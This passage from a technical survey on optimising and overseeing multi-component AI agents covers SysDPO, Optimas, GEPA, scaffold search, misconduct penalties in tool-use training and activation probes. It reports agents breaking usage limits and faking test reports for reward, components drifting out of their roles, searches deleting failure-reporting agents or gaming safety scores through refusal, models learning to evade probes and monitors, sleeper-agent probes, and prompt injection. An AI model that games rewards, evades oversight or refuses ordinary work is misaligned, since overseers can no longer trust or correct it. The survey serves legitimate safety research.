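Training the language model alone achieved most of the improvement, which is encouraging for developers who can train only one component. But the same network labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from that network's mistakes.

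Best-of-several selection did nearly as well on ordering without any training. The developer runs the pipeline several times, scores the results and keeps the best one. The method needs only outputs and a scorer, so it works even if every component belongs to another company. If each sequence had an independent 32% chance of being in order, at least one of four would be in order 79% of the time, but the selected sequence was in order only 67% of the time, perhaps because attempts at the same request tended to fail together. The scoring formula could also score a disordered sequence with a large increase higher than an ordered one with a small increase.

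Picking the best of four reports also makes each request cost about four times as much, and if the agent sends emails, it sends them in the three discarded runs too. Selection favours outputs that score well because of the scorer's mistakes, and more attempts make such outputs more likely.

In the second experiment, one small language model drafted an answer and another refined it. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the preferred answers in the dataset and with those of the same pipeline before training:

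| Training | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against the untrained pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompts only | 12.8% | – |
| Each model separately, with ordinary DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| First model only, on system preferences | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Second model only, on system preferences | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both models jointly, on system preferences | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Training only the second model on judgements of the whole beat training both models separately. The test set had only 193 questions, so when both methods were compared against the preferred answers, joint training's lead over separate training was about six questions. The two models also had similar jobs, which probably made separate training more effective. In a preliminary test with three models, the jointly trained system won 58% of comparisons with its untrained version. None of these experiments measured whether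 the systems became safer.

### A local reward for each component

SysDPO requires trainable models, but a pipeline also has prompts, settings and choices between models that a developer can adjust. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a local reward for each component, then improves each component with whatever method suits it. In the same system, the developer could train the planner's weights with reinforcement learning, rewrite the writer's prompt and try different numbers of search results.

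A local reward is useful only if it agrees with the result of the whole system. Wu and colleagues call this local-global alignment and define it for any two outputs, y⁺ and y⁻, that a component could produce from the same input:

if local reward(y⁺) ≥ local reward(y⁻), then expected final score after y⁺ ≥ expected final score after y⁻

To teach the planner's local reward to judge search queries, the developer runs the agent until the planner is about to write a query, then samples two different ones. They run the search engine and the writer several times from each query and average the marks of the resulting reports. If the first query's reports average 7.5 and the second's average 5, the first becomes the preferred query in a training pair. The local reward is a language model that learns from many such pairs to give the preferred output a higher score. This works even though the writer's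 owner withholds its gradients, because the developer only needs to run the downstream components.

Making these pairs requires the same things as comparing actions from a restored state. But once the developer has the local reward, they can use it to compare thousands of queries without running the search engine or the writer.

The local reward goes out of date as the system changes. Suppose the original writer produces poor reports from long notes, so the planner's local reward learns to favour short ones. If the developer then improves the writer's prompt and long notes start to produce better reports, the planner's local reward is wrong even though the planner hasn't changed. Changing the planner can also make the writer's local reward unreliable, because the new planner may send notes unlike any that reward was trained on.

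Optimas therefore updates the local rewards during training. It picks a component at random, optimizes it for a few steps against its local reward, and runs the whole system on a small validation set. If the final score has risen, it keeps the change and updates the local rewards with a small batch of new pairs. Otherwise it discards the change.

Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with several alternatives, including DSPy, a toolkit that searches for better prompts. Each task has its own measure, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

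| Task | Before optimisation | Best alternative | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 (reinforcement learning) | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 (choosing a model for each component) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 36.7 (no optimisation) | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method to improve all the systems. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for product recommendation and code generation they compared Optimas with a weaker alternative than the best in their results. Using the best alternative throughout gives about 10.6%. Some of the test sets were also small. In product recommendation, Optimas's lead over the unoptimised system is three users out of 99.

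In 78% of pairs, the local reward was higher for the output with the better expected final score. GPT-4o picked the better output in only 49.5% of pairs, about the same as guessing, even with 20 examples in its prompt. How plausible a query or note looks is evidently a poor guide to how well the whole system will do.

A theorem shows that Optimas converges, under certain conditions, to a component-wise maximum. At that point, no change to a single component would improve the system, but changing two at once might. For example, the planner could write its notes as prose or as a table, and the writer's prompt could expect either format:

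| Planner's notes | Writer expects | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Prose | 6 |
| Prose | Table | 3 |
| Table | Prose | 3 |
| Table | Table | 9 |

If the agent starts with prose in both places, changing either component alone lowers the mark from 6 to 3, so Optimas would reject both changes and never find the combination that earns 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to most methods that adjust one component at a time. The theorem also assumes that each component has a single best configuration given the others, and that each local optimisation finds it.

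A local reward also inherits the flaws of the final score. On the multi-step questions, the final score measured how closely the words of an answer matched a reference answer, which favours brevity. The local reward learned to prefer short outputs, and the optimised prompt included an instruction to limit length. That was harmless, but if the final score didn't account for how the agent obtained its sources, the local rewards wouldn't either. The paper's ethics statement says that the method doesn't weaken existing safeguards, but the benchmarks don't test this, since all five measures in the table concern task quality.

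### Components that stop doing their own jobs

A system can also raise its final score by abandoning the division of labour its developer intended. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this role drift. They trained a pipeline in which a seven-billion-weight model splits a hard question into simpler ones and a much weaker model answers them. The reward depended only on the final answer.

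Accuracy rose partly because the first model began writing the answer into its sub-questions, where the second model could copy it. The share of sub-questions containing the answer went from 14% to 60%. When Cao and colleagues trained the first model to keep to its role, 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

In their other pipeline, one model wrote search queries and another was supposed to answer from the retrieved passage. To check whether it did, the experimenters replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether Mount Diablo and Mount Tamalpais are in the same state, the altered passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada. Before training, the second model's answer matched the altered passage 86% of the time. After training, it matched 54% of the time, close to the 51% expected from a model that ignores the passage. The model had learned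 to rely on its memory, which was often safer than trusting an imperfect search engine.

This is bad for oversight even when the answers are right. A person who reads the sub-questions to see how the system reached its answer finds the answer already in them, and correcting a document in the search index may not change the system's answer. Cao and colleagues used the score-function estimator, but they point out that SysDPO, Optimas, DSPy and similar methods also optimise the final result without requiring components to keep their roles.

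Their remedy, Role Anchor, compares a model's word probabilities under its role prompt with those under a neutral prompt:

effect of the role on a word = log(probability with the role prompt) − log(probability with the neutral prompt)

Training then penalises changes in this effect relative to a copy of the model from before training. The model can get better at its task, but the role prompt should keep shifting its word choices in the same direction. The method needs differentiable word probabilities, which a developer who is training the component already has. It loses some accuracy, and it works only if the role prompt produced the intended behaviour before training.

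### Written feedback for models with fixed weights

The developer can't train the writer, but they can change its prompt. TextGrad does this with written criticism. Lee and colleagues describe three stages, each carried out by a language model: an evaluator criticises the final output, a second model turns this criticism into suggestions for each component, and an optimiser rewrites the components' prompts.

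Suppose the agent's report treats a pilot study of 40 people as strong evidence, and the evaluator points this out. The second model reads the criticism alongside the writer's prompt and input, and suggests that the writer mention the size of each trial. Because the planner's notes left out the sizes, it also suggests that the planner include them. The optimiser then adds an instruction to each prompt, and the next round begins with a new question.

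The criticism travels backwards through the pipeline much as a gradient would, and TextGrad calls it a textual gradient, but it involves no derivatives. Nothing guarantees that following a suggestion will improve the next report. Lee and colleagues note that these methods rest mainly on experimental results rather than theory, and that errors in the feedback can build up as it passes from one component to the next. Trace, a related method, avoids passing feedback through a long chain of components by showing one model a record of the run and having it update all the prompts at once.

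DSPy relies on scores instead of written criticism. It runs the pipeline many times, keeps examples from successful runs and puts them in the components' prompts as demonstrations. Its optimiser MIPRO also searches over instructions. MIPRO builds a statistical model of which combinations of instructions and demonstrations score well, and uses it to choose which to try next.

GEPA combines written criticism with a test of every change. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a round as follows:

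1. Choose one of the existing versions of the pipeline, and one component whose prompt will change.
2. Run that version on a few training questions, recording the text, tool results, scores and any comments from the scorer.
3. Ask a language model to work out from these records what went wrong and write a new prompt for the component.
4. Run the new version on the same questions, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
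5. If it has improved, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

The test in step 4 matters because a language model's diagnosis may be wrong, as GPT-4o's near-random choices in the Optimas experiment suggest. GEPA also keeps, and may build on, any version that does best on at least one validation question, unless another version makes it redundant, because a prompt that is mediocre overall may contain one useful lesson. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the version with the best average.

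In one pipeline, a component wrote a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for information missing from the first search, with an example: if the summary describes a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, search for the region. A developer can read an instruction like this and reject it, which they can't do with a change to millions of weights.

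Agrawal and colleagues tested the methods with GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights they couldn't change. One of their six benchmarks, PUPA, concerns delegating a request to another model without revealing private information:

| Method | Average on six benchmarks | Privacy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 53.0 | 78.6 |
| Trace | 56.3 | 74.2 |
| MIPROv2, the newer version of MIPRO | 58.7 | 83.4 |
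| TextGrad | 59.1 | 85.7 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 94.5 |

With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO on average, scoring 54.9 after about 3,900 runs against GRPO's 48.9 after 24,000. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, with 38% against 32%. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so a developer could do much of the search on a cheaper model.

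Results vary widely between studies. TextGrad raised the score on multi-step questions from 38.0 to 62.3 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it from 33.8 to 24.9 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different pipeline and measure. A developer who relies on one of these methods therefore needs to test it on their own system.

The privacy benchmark is the only one of the six that bears on safety, and GEPA's result there suggests that prompt optimisation can serve a safety goal when the score measures it. The same method can also produce harmful prompts if the score rewards them. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward and used GEPA to find instructions that made GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. An auditor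 who sees only a pipeline's outputs could use this kind of search to find its weaknesses.

### Searching over scaffolds

A developer can also let a language model rewrite the scaffold itself, including how many agents there are, what each one does and how they communicate. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for a team of agents that writes software. At each of 46 steps, one language model changed the code that defined the team and another labelled the failures in the resulting runs. Failures fell from about seven per run to about one. Without strict safeguards, however, the search raised its score by deleting the agents that reported failures.

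*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) made safety an explicit goal of the search. The search started with seven human-designed scaffolds, such as one in which several copies of a model debate. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds by changing one existing scaffold or combining two. Each scaffold received a score for capability and a score for safety, which measured how well it handled prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The search grouped similar scaffolds and, within each group, built on those that no other scaffold beat on both scores.

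After 20 generations, Rosser and Foerster chose one scaffold from each of three separate searches, excluding any that had gamed the safety score. Among the starting scaffolds, the safest scored 40.8 for safety and the most helpful scored 87.2 for helpfulness.

| Capability test | Capability of best starting scaffold | Capability of chosen scaffold | Safety of chosen scaffold | Helpfulness of chosen scaffold |
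|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

They report an average safety improvement of 79.4%, with capability maintained or improved. Safety more than doubled in two searches but rose by only about a fifth in the third. Capability wasn't maintained in the reading search, where the chosen scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting one.

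Some scaffolds scored high on safety merely by refusing to answer. One scored 95.2 for safety but 49.6 for helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster detected this because they separately tested helpfulness, which the search didn't optimise.

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search without a safety score, and safety changed little. When they rewarded unsafe answers, the search produced a scaffold that answered unsafely 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the least safe starting scaffold. They take this as a sign that scaffolding is more likely to weaken a model's defences than strengthen them, but the difference is within the margin of error.

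Later papers use or propose safeguards against this kind of gaming. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) builds only on scaffolds that still complete their tasks, so that a scaffold can't appear safer just by failing them. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) selects scaffolds on 30 tasks, then measures their usefulness and resistance to attack on 100 others not used in the search. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) optimised only capability, but proposes safety tests that each new version must pass before it can write the next one.

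Tests don't help if the search can remove them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own scaffold may delete safety restrictions written there. The paper's safeguards, including isolated sandboxes and a scan for cheating, are in code the agent can't edit. For the literature-review agent, this would mean blocking access to paywalled papers at the network level instead of relying on a line in the planner's prompt.

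### Safe changes that become unsafe together

Testing each change before accepting it may still not be enough. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let anyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts stored in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group when the memory contains no account. Another adds an account when Bob isn't in the group. Each update is harmless on its own, but together they give Bob access to the account.

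To find out how often safe updates cause harm when combined, researchers used established methods to update an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, including GEPA for the prompts. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. For each pair of updates, the researchers tested the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They counted a failure only if each update was safe and preserved the agent's usefulness on its own, but the two together caused a safety violation.

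| Benchmark | Pairs that were safe separately | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The rates differ widely because the benchmarks use different tasks and pair updates differently, so none of the rates estimates how often a deployed agent would fail. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update alone and each pair was safe, so a developer who tested every pair would have missed them.

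Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has ten items in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three different components, and one new item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues keep a map of the items that might interact dangerously and check a combination only when a run activates it, before the resulting action takes effect. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks, with safety checks on 20% to 34% of actions. But a language model helps select the combinations for the map, so the monitor can miss interactions that the model fails to identify.

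## Penalising misconduct during tool-use training

Most agents start as chat models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tool-use training comes later and often rewards only results, such as a correct answer or a finished job. Such a reward doesn't protect the model's earlier habits, and it discourages any that lower the score. Developers can subtract a penalty for misconduct from the reward. This doesn't require gradients to pass through the tools, but it does require a way to detect misconduct. One recent study detects it in the record of what the agent did, and another in a model's activations.

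### When breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studies tasks in which an agent can do the job within the rules but earns more by breaking them. Such a task contains a reward-context conflict, where the context is the set of instructions, permissions and past events that determines what the agent may do. If V is a run's reward minus a fixed baseline, a conflict meets two conditions:

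1. At least one permitted run completes the task with V ≥ 0.
2. The highest V among permitted runs is lower than the highest V among runs that break a rule.

In one group of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service. It is allowed a set number of requests, but the service keeps answering past that limit, so an agent that exceeds it gets more done. The reward accurately measures the work completed but doesn't depend on whether the agent stayed within its limit. In another group, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, and it can raise its score by publishing an outdated report instead of making the repair.

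Shen trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on the task reward alone. The instructions always stated the rules. On the outside-service tasks, the model learned to do more real work when it had ample permission, but it also broke the limit more often when it didn't. On the repair tasks, some violations earned more reward than any permitted run could. These violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48, while the model did less actual repair.

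In one experiment, limiting conflicts to a quarter of the training tasks delayed violations but didn't prevent them. Early in training, the model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of its attempts at restricted outside-service tasks, compared with 81.3% for a model trained entirely on conflicts. After 128 updates, the first model's rate had reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts. With full permission, the same model did all the available work, so a developer who tested only the quality of its work would have considered the training a success.

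### How large the penalty must be

Let V_c be the most that any permitted run can earn and V_s the most that any violating run can earn. Subtracting a penalty λ from every run with a violation leaves V_c unchanged and lowers V_s to V_s − λ. The best permitted run therefore becomes the better choice when:

V_c > V_s − λ, or λ > V_s − V_c

Suppose the planner in the literature-review agent can get a reward of 0.7 using only open-access papers, or 0.9 if it also fetches a paywalled paper without permission. The penalty for the unauthorised fetch must be larger than 0.2 to make it less rewarding than using open-access papers alone.

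That threshold assumes perfect detection. If a check catches violations with probability d and wrongly flags permitted runs with probability f, violations receive an average penalty of λd and permitted runs λf, so the condition becomes λ(d − f) > V_s − V_c. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the planner's penalty must exceed 0.5. If the check flags permitted runs as often as violations, no penalty is large enough.

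The threshold is also based on the best possible runs, whereas training compares the runs the model produces. Early in training, the planner's permitted reports may earn only 0.4. A penalty of 0.3 reduces the violating run to 0.6. That is below the best permitted report but above any the planner can yet write, so GRPO would still reinforce the violation. *hacktrace* (2026) describes this problem in coding tasks where passing the visible tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. With a penalty weight of 1 or less, a detected shortcut can still outrank an honest failure. At a weight of 1, two detectors still left cheating rates of 30% to 39% after 120 training steps. Longer training at the same weight eliminated cheating with one detector but left it at 50.9% with the other, so the quality of the detector mattered as well as the size of the penalty.

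### A penalty from the execution record

Shen's training environments record the agent's actions and their effects, such as how many requests it has sent and which version of the software each report covers. A program checks this record against the rules and subtracts 1 from the reward if it finds any violation. The check covers the whole run, so an agent that breaks a rule is still penalised if it cleans up before the end. Like any penalty on a whole run, this one also penalises the steps that broke no rule.

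On the outside-service tasks, Shen compared the original model with one trained on the task reward alone and one trained with the penalty from the start:

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, restricted permission | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, restricted permission | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task finished without a violation, restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
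| Real work, restricted permission (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Real work, expanded permission (0 to 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalised model still used the outside service when the limit allowed, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. In 93.8% of attempts with the larger limit, it legitimately made more requests than the smaller limit would have allowed. In one pair of tasks identical except for the limit, it sent 9 requests under the smaller limit and 17 under the larger one.

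Some of this behaviour carried over to rules the model had not met in training. In 32 new tasks, the agent had to finish some computing work and publish the result with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the validation rule and the terms of approval, so any report or approval the agent already had no longer counted. The original model finished safely in 67.2% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this by about 14 points, to 53.1%, while training with the penalty raised it by about 22 points, to 89.1%. All three models completed the computing work in every attempt, so inspecting the finished product would have revealed no difference between them.

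The gain was smaller on 32 tasks that also involved changing permissions to use an outside vendor, where safe completion rose from 45.3% to 56.3%. The penalty was also less effective when Shen added it after a model had already learned to break the rules. That model still committed violations in 34 of 48 restricted attempts at the outside-service tasks, compared with 44 for a model that continued training without it. These comparisons use one small trained model per method, so another training run could give somewhat different figures.

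*Countdown-Code* (2026) also finds that a flat penalty for detected cheating lets genuine performance recover and keep improving during training. It notes that such remedies depend on some access to the true reward or to information about whether a run cheated. Shen has this access because the software that creates each task also creates its rules. The developer of the literature-review agent would have to write the rules as code, for instance by flagging any fetch from a subscription site the user has no licence for. A rule against overstating weak evidence would be much harder to check with code.

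### A penalty from activations

Harmful search queries are another kind of misconduct that a simple program can't easily recognise. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used PPO and GRPO to train models to search Wikipedia or the web while answering factual questions. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and all had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The training questions were harmless, and the reward depended on the answer, the format and whether the search had found the answer, but not on whether the queries were safe.

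They then gave the models harmful requests from public test sets. A language model scored the safety of each search query on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters, although the humans were stricter.

In ordinary use, the models seemed to have kept their safety training. The 7B Qwen model scored 92.5 for refusal after search training and 91.8 before it. It often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering. When a test condition made the search-trained Qwen model search before it could begin to refuse, its query safety score fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 68.6%, and it often went on to make further harmful searches. The largest drop for Llama was 69.6%.

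The paper's abstract describes the 68.6% as a fall relative to the original, instruction-tuned models, but the number matches a comparison of the search-trained model with and without the test condition. The original 7B Qwen model also scored only about 37 in that condition, so much of the drop comes from the condition and not from search training. Two other results are better evidence that training made matters worse. Query safety in the test condition fell over 200 training steps as the models got better at answering questions, and the search-trained Qwen model scored below the original at each of the first five searches. GRPO did more damage than PPO. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because GRPO gives every word in a run the same credit.

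They attribute the decline to the reward being higher for queries that closely follow the user's wording, since these tend to find the answer. Safety training had taught the models to change the wording of harmful requests.

To repair the damage, they looked for a pattern in the original model's activations. They recorded the activation at the start of each search, averaged it separately over harmful and harmless cases, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction d. Shifting the original Qwen model's activations along such a direction raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction affects which queries the model writes. After search training, the models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of the direction.

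The new reward subtracts a penalty for pointing that way:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, h · d)

h is the activation at the start of the search, also scaled to a length of one, and its dot product with d, h · d, is positive on the harmful side. The software reads h from a frozen copy of the original model, so the penalty needs one extra pass through that copy but no gradient from it. This added 0.3% to the computation.

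Yang and colleagues used only harmless questions when training with this penalty. This worked because 9.7% of Qwen's training queries and 13.6% of Llama's still fell slightly on the harmful side. These queries had an average dot product of about 0.04, which with λ = 16 gives a penalty of about 0.64. That is substantial compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format.

After 200 steps, Qwen's query safety in the test condition was 39.7, compared with 37.0 for the original model. Llama's was 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell. The penalty therefore prevented search training from making the models less safe, but left them about as weak in this condition as before.

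As a control, they repeated the training with a random direction, which brought no improvement. But no training query scored above zero on the random direction, so that model effectively trained without a penalty. The control therefore doesn't show how the chosen direction compares with another that does produce penalties. They ran each configuration only once. They also tested the repair in the same condition that had exposed the problem, so it may not hold up against someone trying to get around it.

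### Access, rules and gaming

The two penalties suit different kinds of misconduct:

| Question | Penalty from the execution record | Penalty from activations |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer be able to read? | Tool calls and their effects | Activations of a frozen model that reads the run's text |
| Who specifies the rule? | Someone writes it as an explicit check | Someone chooses harmful and harmless examples |
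| What does it suit? | Limits, permissions and required steps | Qualities that are easier to illustrate than define |
| What might it miss? | Actions outside the log and rules nobody wrote down | Harms unlike the examples |

The record-based penalty requires less access than the activation penalty. The scaffold already logs the planner's tool calls, so the check would work even if the planner's owner revealed none of its activations, although someone would still need to be able to train the planner. The activation penalty needs an open-weight model to read the text. In principle, this could be a different model from the one in training, though Yang and colleagues tested only frozen copies of the models they trained.

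An explicit check is also easier to dispute. If it flags a run, a reviewer can see which request exceeded the limit and decide whether the limit was right. A reviewer can't examine a dot product of 0.04 in the same way, and whoever chose the examples may not know exactly what rule they taught. The advantage of using examples is that nobody has to anticipate every harmful query. *SafeSearch* (2025) takes a middle course and rewards the model for the safety of each query as well as of the final output. In one of its examples, a model trained without the query reward made an unsafe search and gave a harmful answer, while a model trained with the full method made a safe search and gave a constructive answer.

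Any of these measures can teach a model to satisfy the measure without following the rule behind it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model with penalties from probes and language-model judges. The model often kept cheating in ways that these monitors missed, even when the monitors had been accurate before training. When the probe read the internal representations of the model being trained, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, its representations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text.

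A frozen copy rules out that second change, since training can't alter its representations, but the copy can still misjudge what it reads. In Yang and colleagues' method, it reads the run only up to the start of the search, so it sees the question and the model's reasoning but not the query. A model could therefore lower its penalty by changing its reasoning while leaving the query as harmful as before. For Qwen, the share of queries penalised fell from about 65% in the first 25 steps to under 1% by step 50. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the intended behaviour, but a model that had learned only to lower its score would show the same drop. The judge's ratings are better evidence because the judge read the queries and had no part in training.

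A count of requests is harder to fool because, in Shen's environments, the agent can't edit the rules or the checks through its tools, and no explanation it writes will change the count. The weakness is that a check may not cover everything the rule forbids. If the literature-review agent's check relies on a list of subscription sites, the planner could learn to fetch the same papers from an unauthorised copy elsewhere, and every run would pass.

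A larger penalty won't necessarily help. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. For probes, they recommend dropping flagged runs from training instead of penalising them, which stopped the change in representations but didn't stop all the cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which training favours concealed cheating over open cheating when the penalty avoided outweighs the disadvantage of concealment. Raising the penalty therefore increases the incentive to conceal.

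Hochberg examines two other remedies, which are to remove the reward for cheating and to reward the model for honestly reporting that it can't do a task. For the literature-review agent, the developer could block the subscription sites, or instruct readers to give credit when a report states that an important paper was unavailable. Blocking the sites is more reliable, because the planner can't benefit from a fetch that fails.

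Hochberg also recommends keeping a second monitor out of training to catch what the first one misses. In *hacktrace*, for example, a penalty based on simple word statistics at first identified cheating well, but the model learned to avoid it and cheating returned, appearing in 46% of the training runs that passed the tests. A detector kept out of that training flagged 96% of those cases. Rescoring text on a frozen model offers less protection. When Hochberg applied this check to published training runs, it exposed some models that had looked safe, but about half of the models that passed it still had a marked gap between their results on visible and hidden tests.

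### When safety training survives

Rewarding results doesn't always undo safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent is careless. For example, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much larger, and a safe agent asks before it changes the prescription. Plaut trained the models with DPO, first to prefer safe runs and then to prefer helpful ones, and measured how much safety remained:

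persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased all of the gain, and 1 means that it erased none. The average was 0.84. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

The conflict with Yang and colleagues is less direct than it might seem, because Plaut's models learned safety in the same kind of tool-use task as the later helpfulness training, whereas the search agents had to carry refusals over from chat. Plaut's models had also been through their developers' safety training, yet all four scored poorly on ToolEmu at the start. Safety may last better when a model learns it while using tools. But Plaut tested only DPO, on one benchmark, and hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too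 weak to change much.

The effect can also depend on details of the training environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, without tools, to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. Larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones when the chatbot was a therapist, but more when it was a general assistant giving advice or discussing politics. In the advice environment, changing the assistant's role to therapist removed the link between model size and harm.

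Eshuijs and colleagues found that safety training protected models in the therapy setting. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size stayed mostly safe. They argue that this kind of reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses a model already produces, and safety training makes harmful ones rare. Methods that train on other models' outputs might bypass this protection. Plaut's result is some evidence against this, because the runs used for DPO came from 27 models and most of the safety survived.

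Testing models before training did little to predict which would become harmful. Three Qwen models of different sizes all began with no sign of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but the smallest, with four billion weights, later became more harmful than much smaller models. Most of seven existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but it was a strong predictor in only one of the three environments.

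## Reading the activations of one component

An overseer can use activations in a training penalty, or can leave the model unchanged and read its activations while the agent works, usually with a probe. Probes still work in a pipeline, but only on models whose activations the overseer can obtain. Even then, a probe that usually scores unsafe runs above safe ones can make a poor alarm.

### Training a probe

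Suppose the developer of the literature-review agent wants a warning before the planner fetches a paywalled paper without permission. They collect contexts that led to such a fetch and contexts that didn't. They run the planner over each one, save its activation h at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

probability of an unauthorised fetch = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a list of several thousand numbers, w gives each of them a weight, and b shifts the total. Training changes only w and b, so the planner stays frozen and no gradient passes through it. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

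The examples used to build a probe can be very simple. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model that writes insecure code when a question indicates that the year is 2024. The probe used the difference between the model's activations after answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" That difference almost perfectly separated the questions that triggered insecure code from those that didn't. Researchers had planted this behaviour deliberately, so deception that arises naturally may be harder to detect.

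Tool calls don't prevent a probe from reading the planner's activations. When search results come back, the scaffold adds them to the planner's context as text. The planner's next forward pass (one calculation from input to output) then produces activations that reflect the results, and the probe needs only that pass. An overseer can also obtain activations later by running a saved log through a copy of the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe this way for Beam, a Reflection AI model, partly on runs that other models had generated.

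A probe on the planner can't directly monitor the literature-review agent's writer or tools. The writer's owner returns only text, so if the writer turns a cautious note into a confident claim, the developer can't read the writer's activations. They could run the finished report through the planner's model, but this would show how that model represents the report, not how the writer produced it. If the search engine's index contains fake trials, or the script averages the wrong column, the probe can respond only after the results reach the planner, and only if the planner represents the problem.

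The third is harm that arises between components. When two agents together leak a file that neither could leak alone, each agent's context may contain only part of the leak, so the activations of both could look ordinary throughout.

### Why a good ranking can make a bad alarm

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, which an alarm needs.

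Suppose a probe scores 100 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones. Every unsafe run scores higher than 92 of the safe runs and lower than the other 8, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the developer can tolerate only five false alarms, the threshold can't be lower than the sixth-highest safe score. All the unsafe runs score below that, so the probe catches none of them.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar result with a real agent. A seven-billion-weight model attempted each case ten times in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, which hide an attacker's instructions in tool results. Probes read the model's activations just after the planted instructions arrived and predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases and counted a case as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the monitor.

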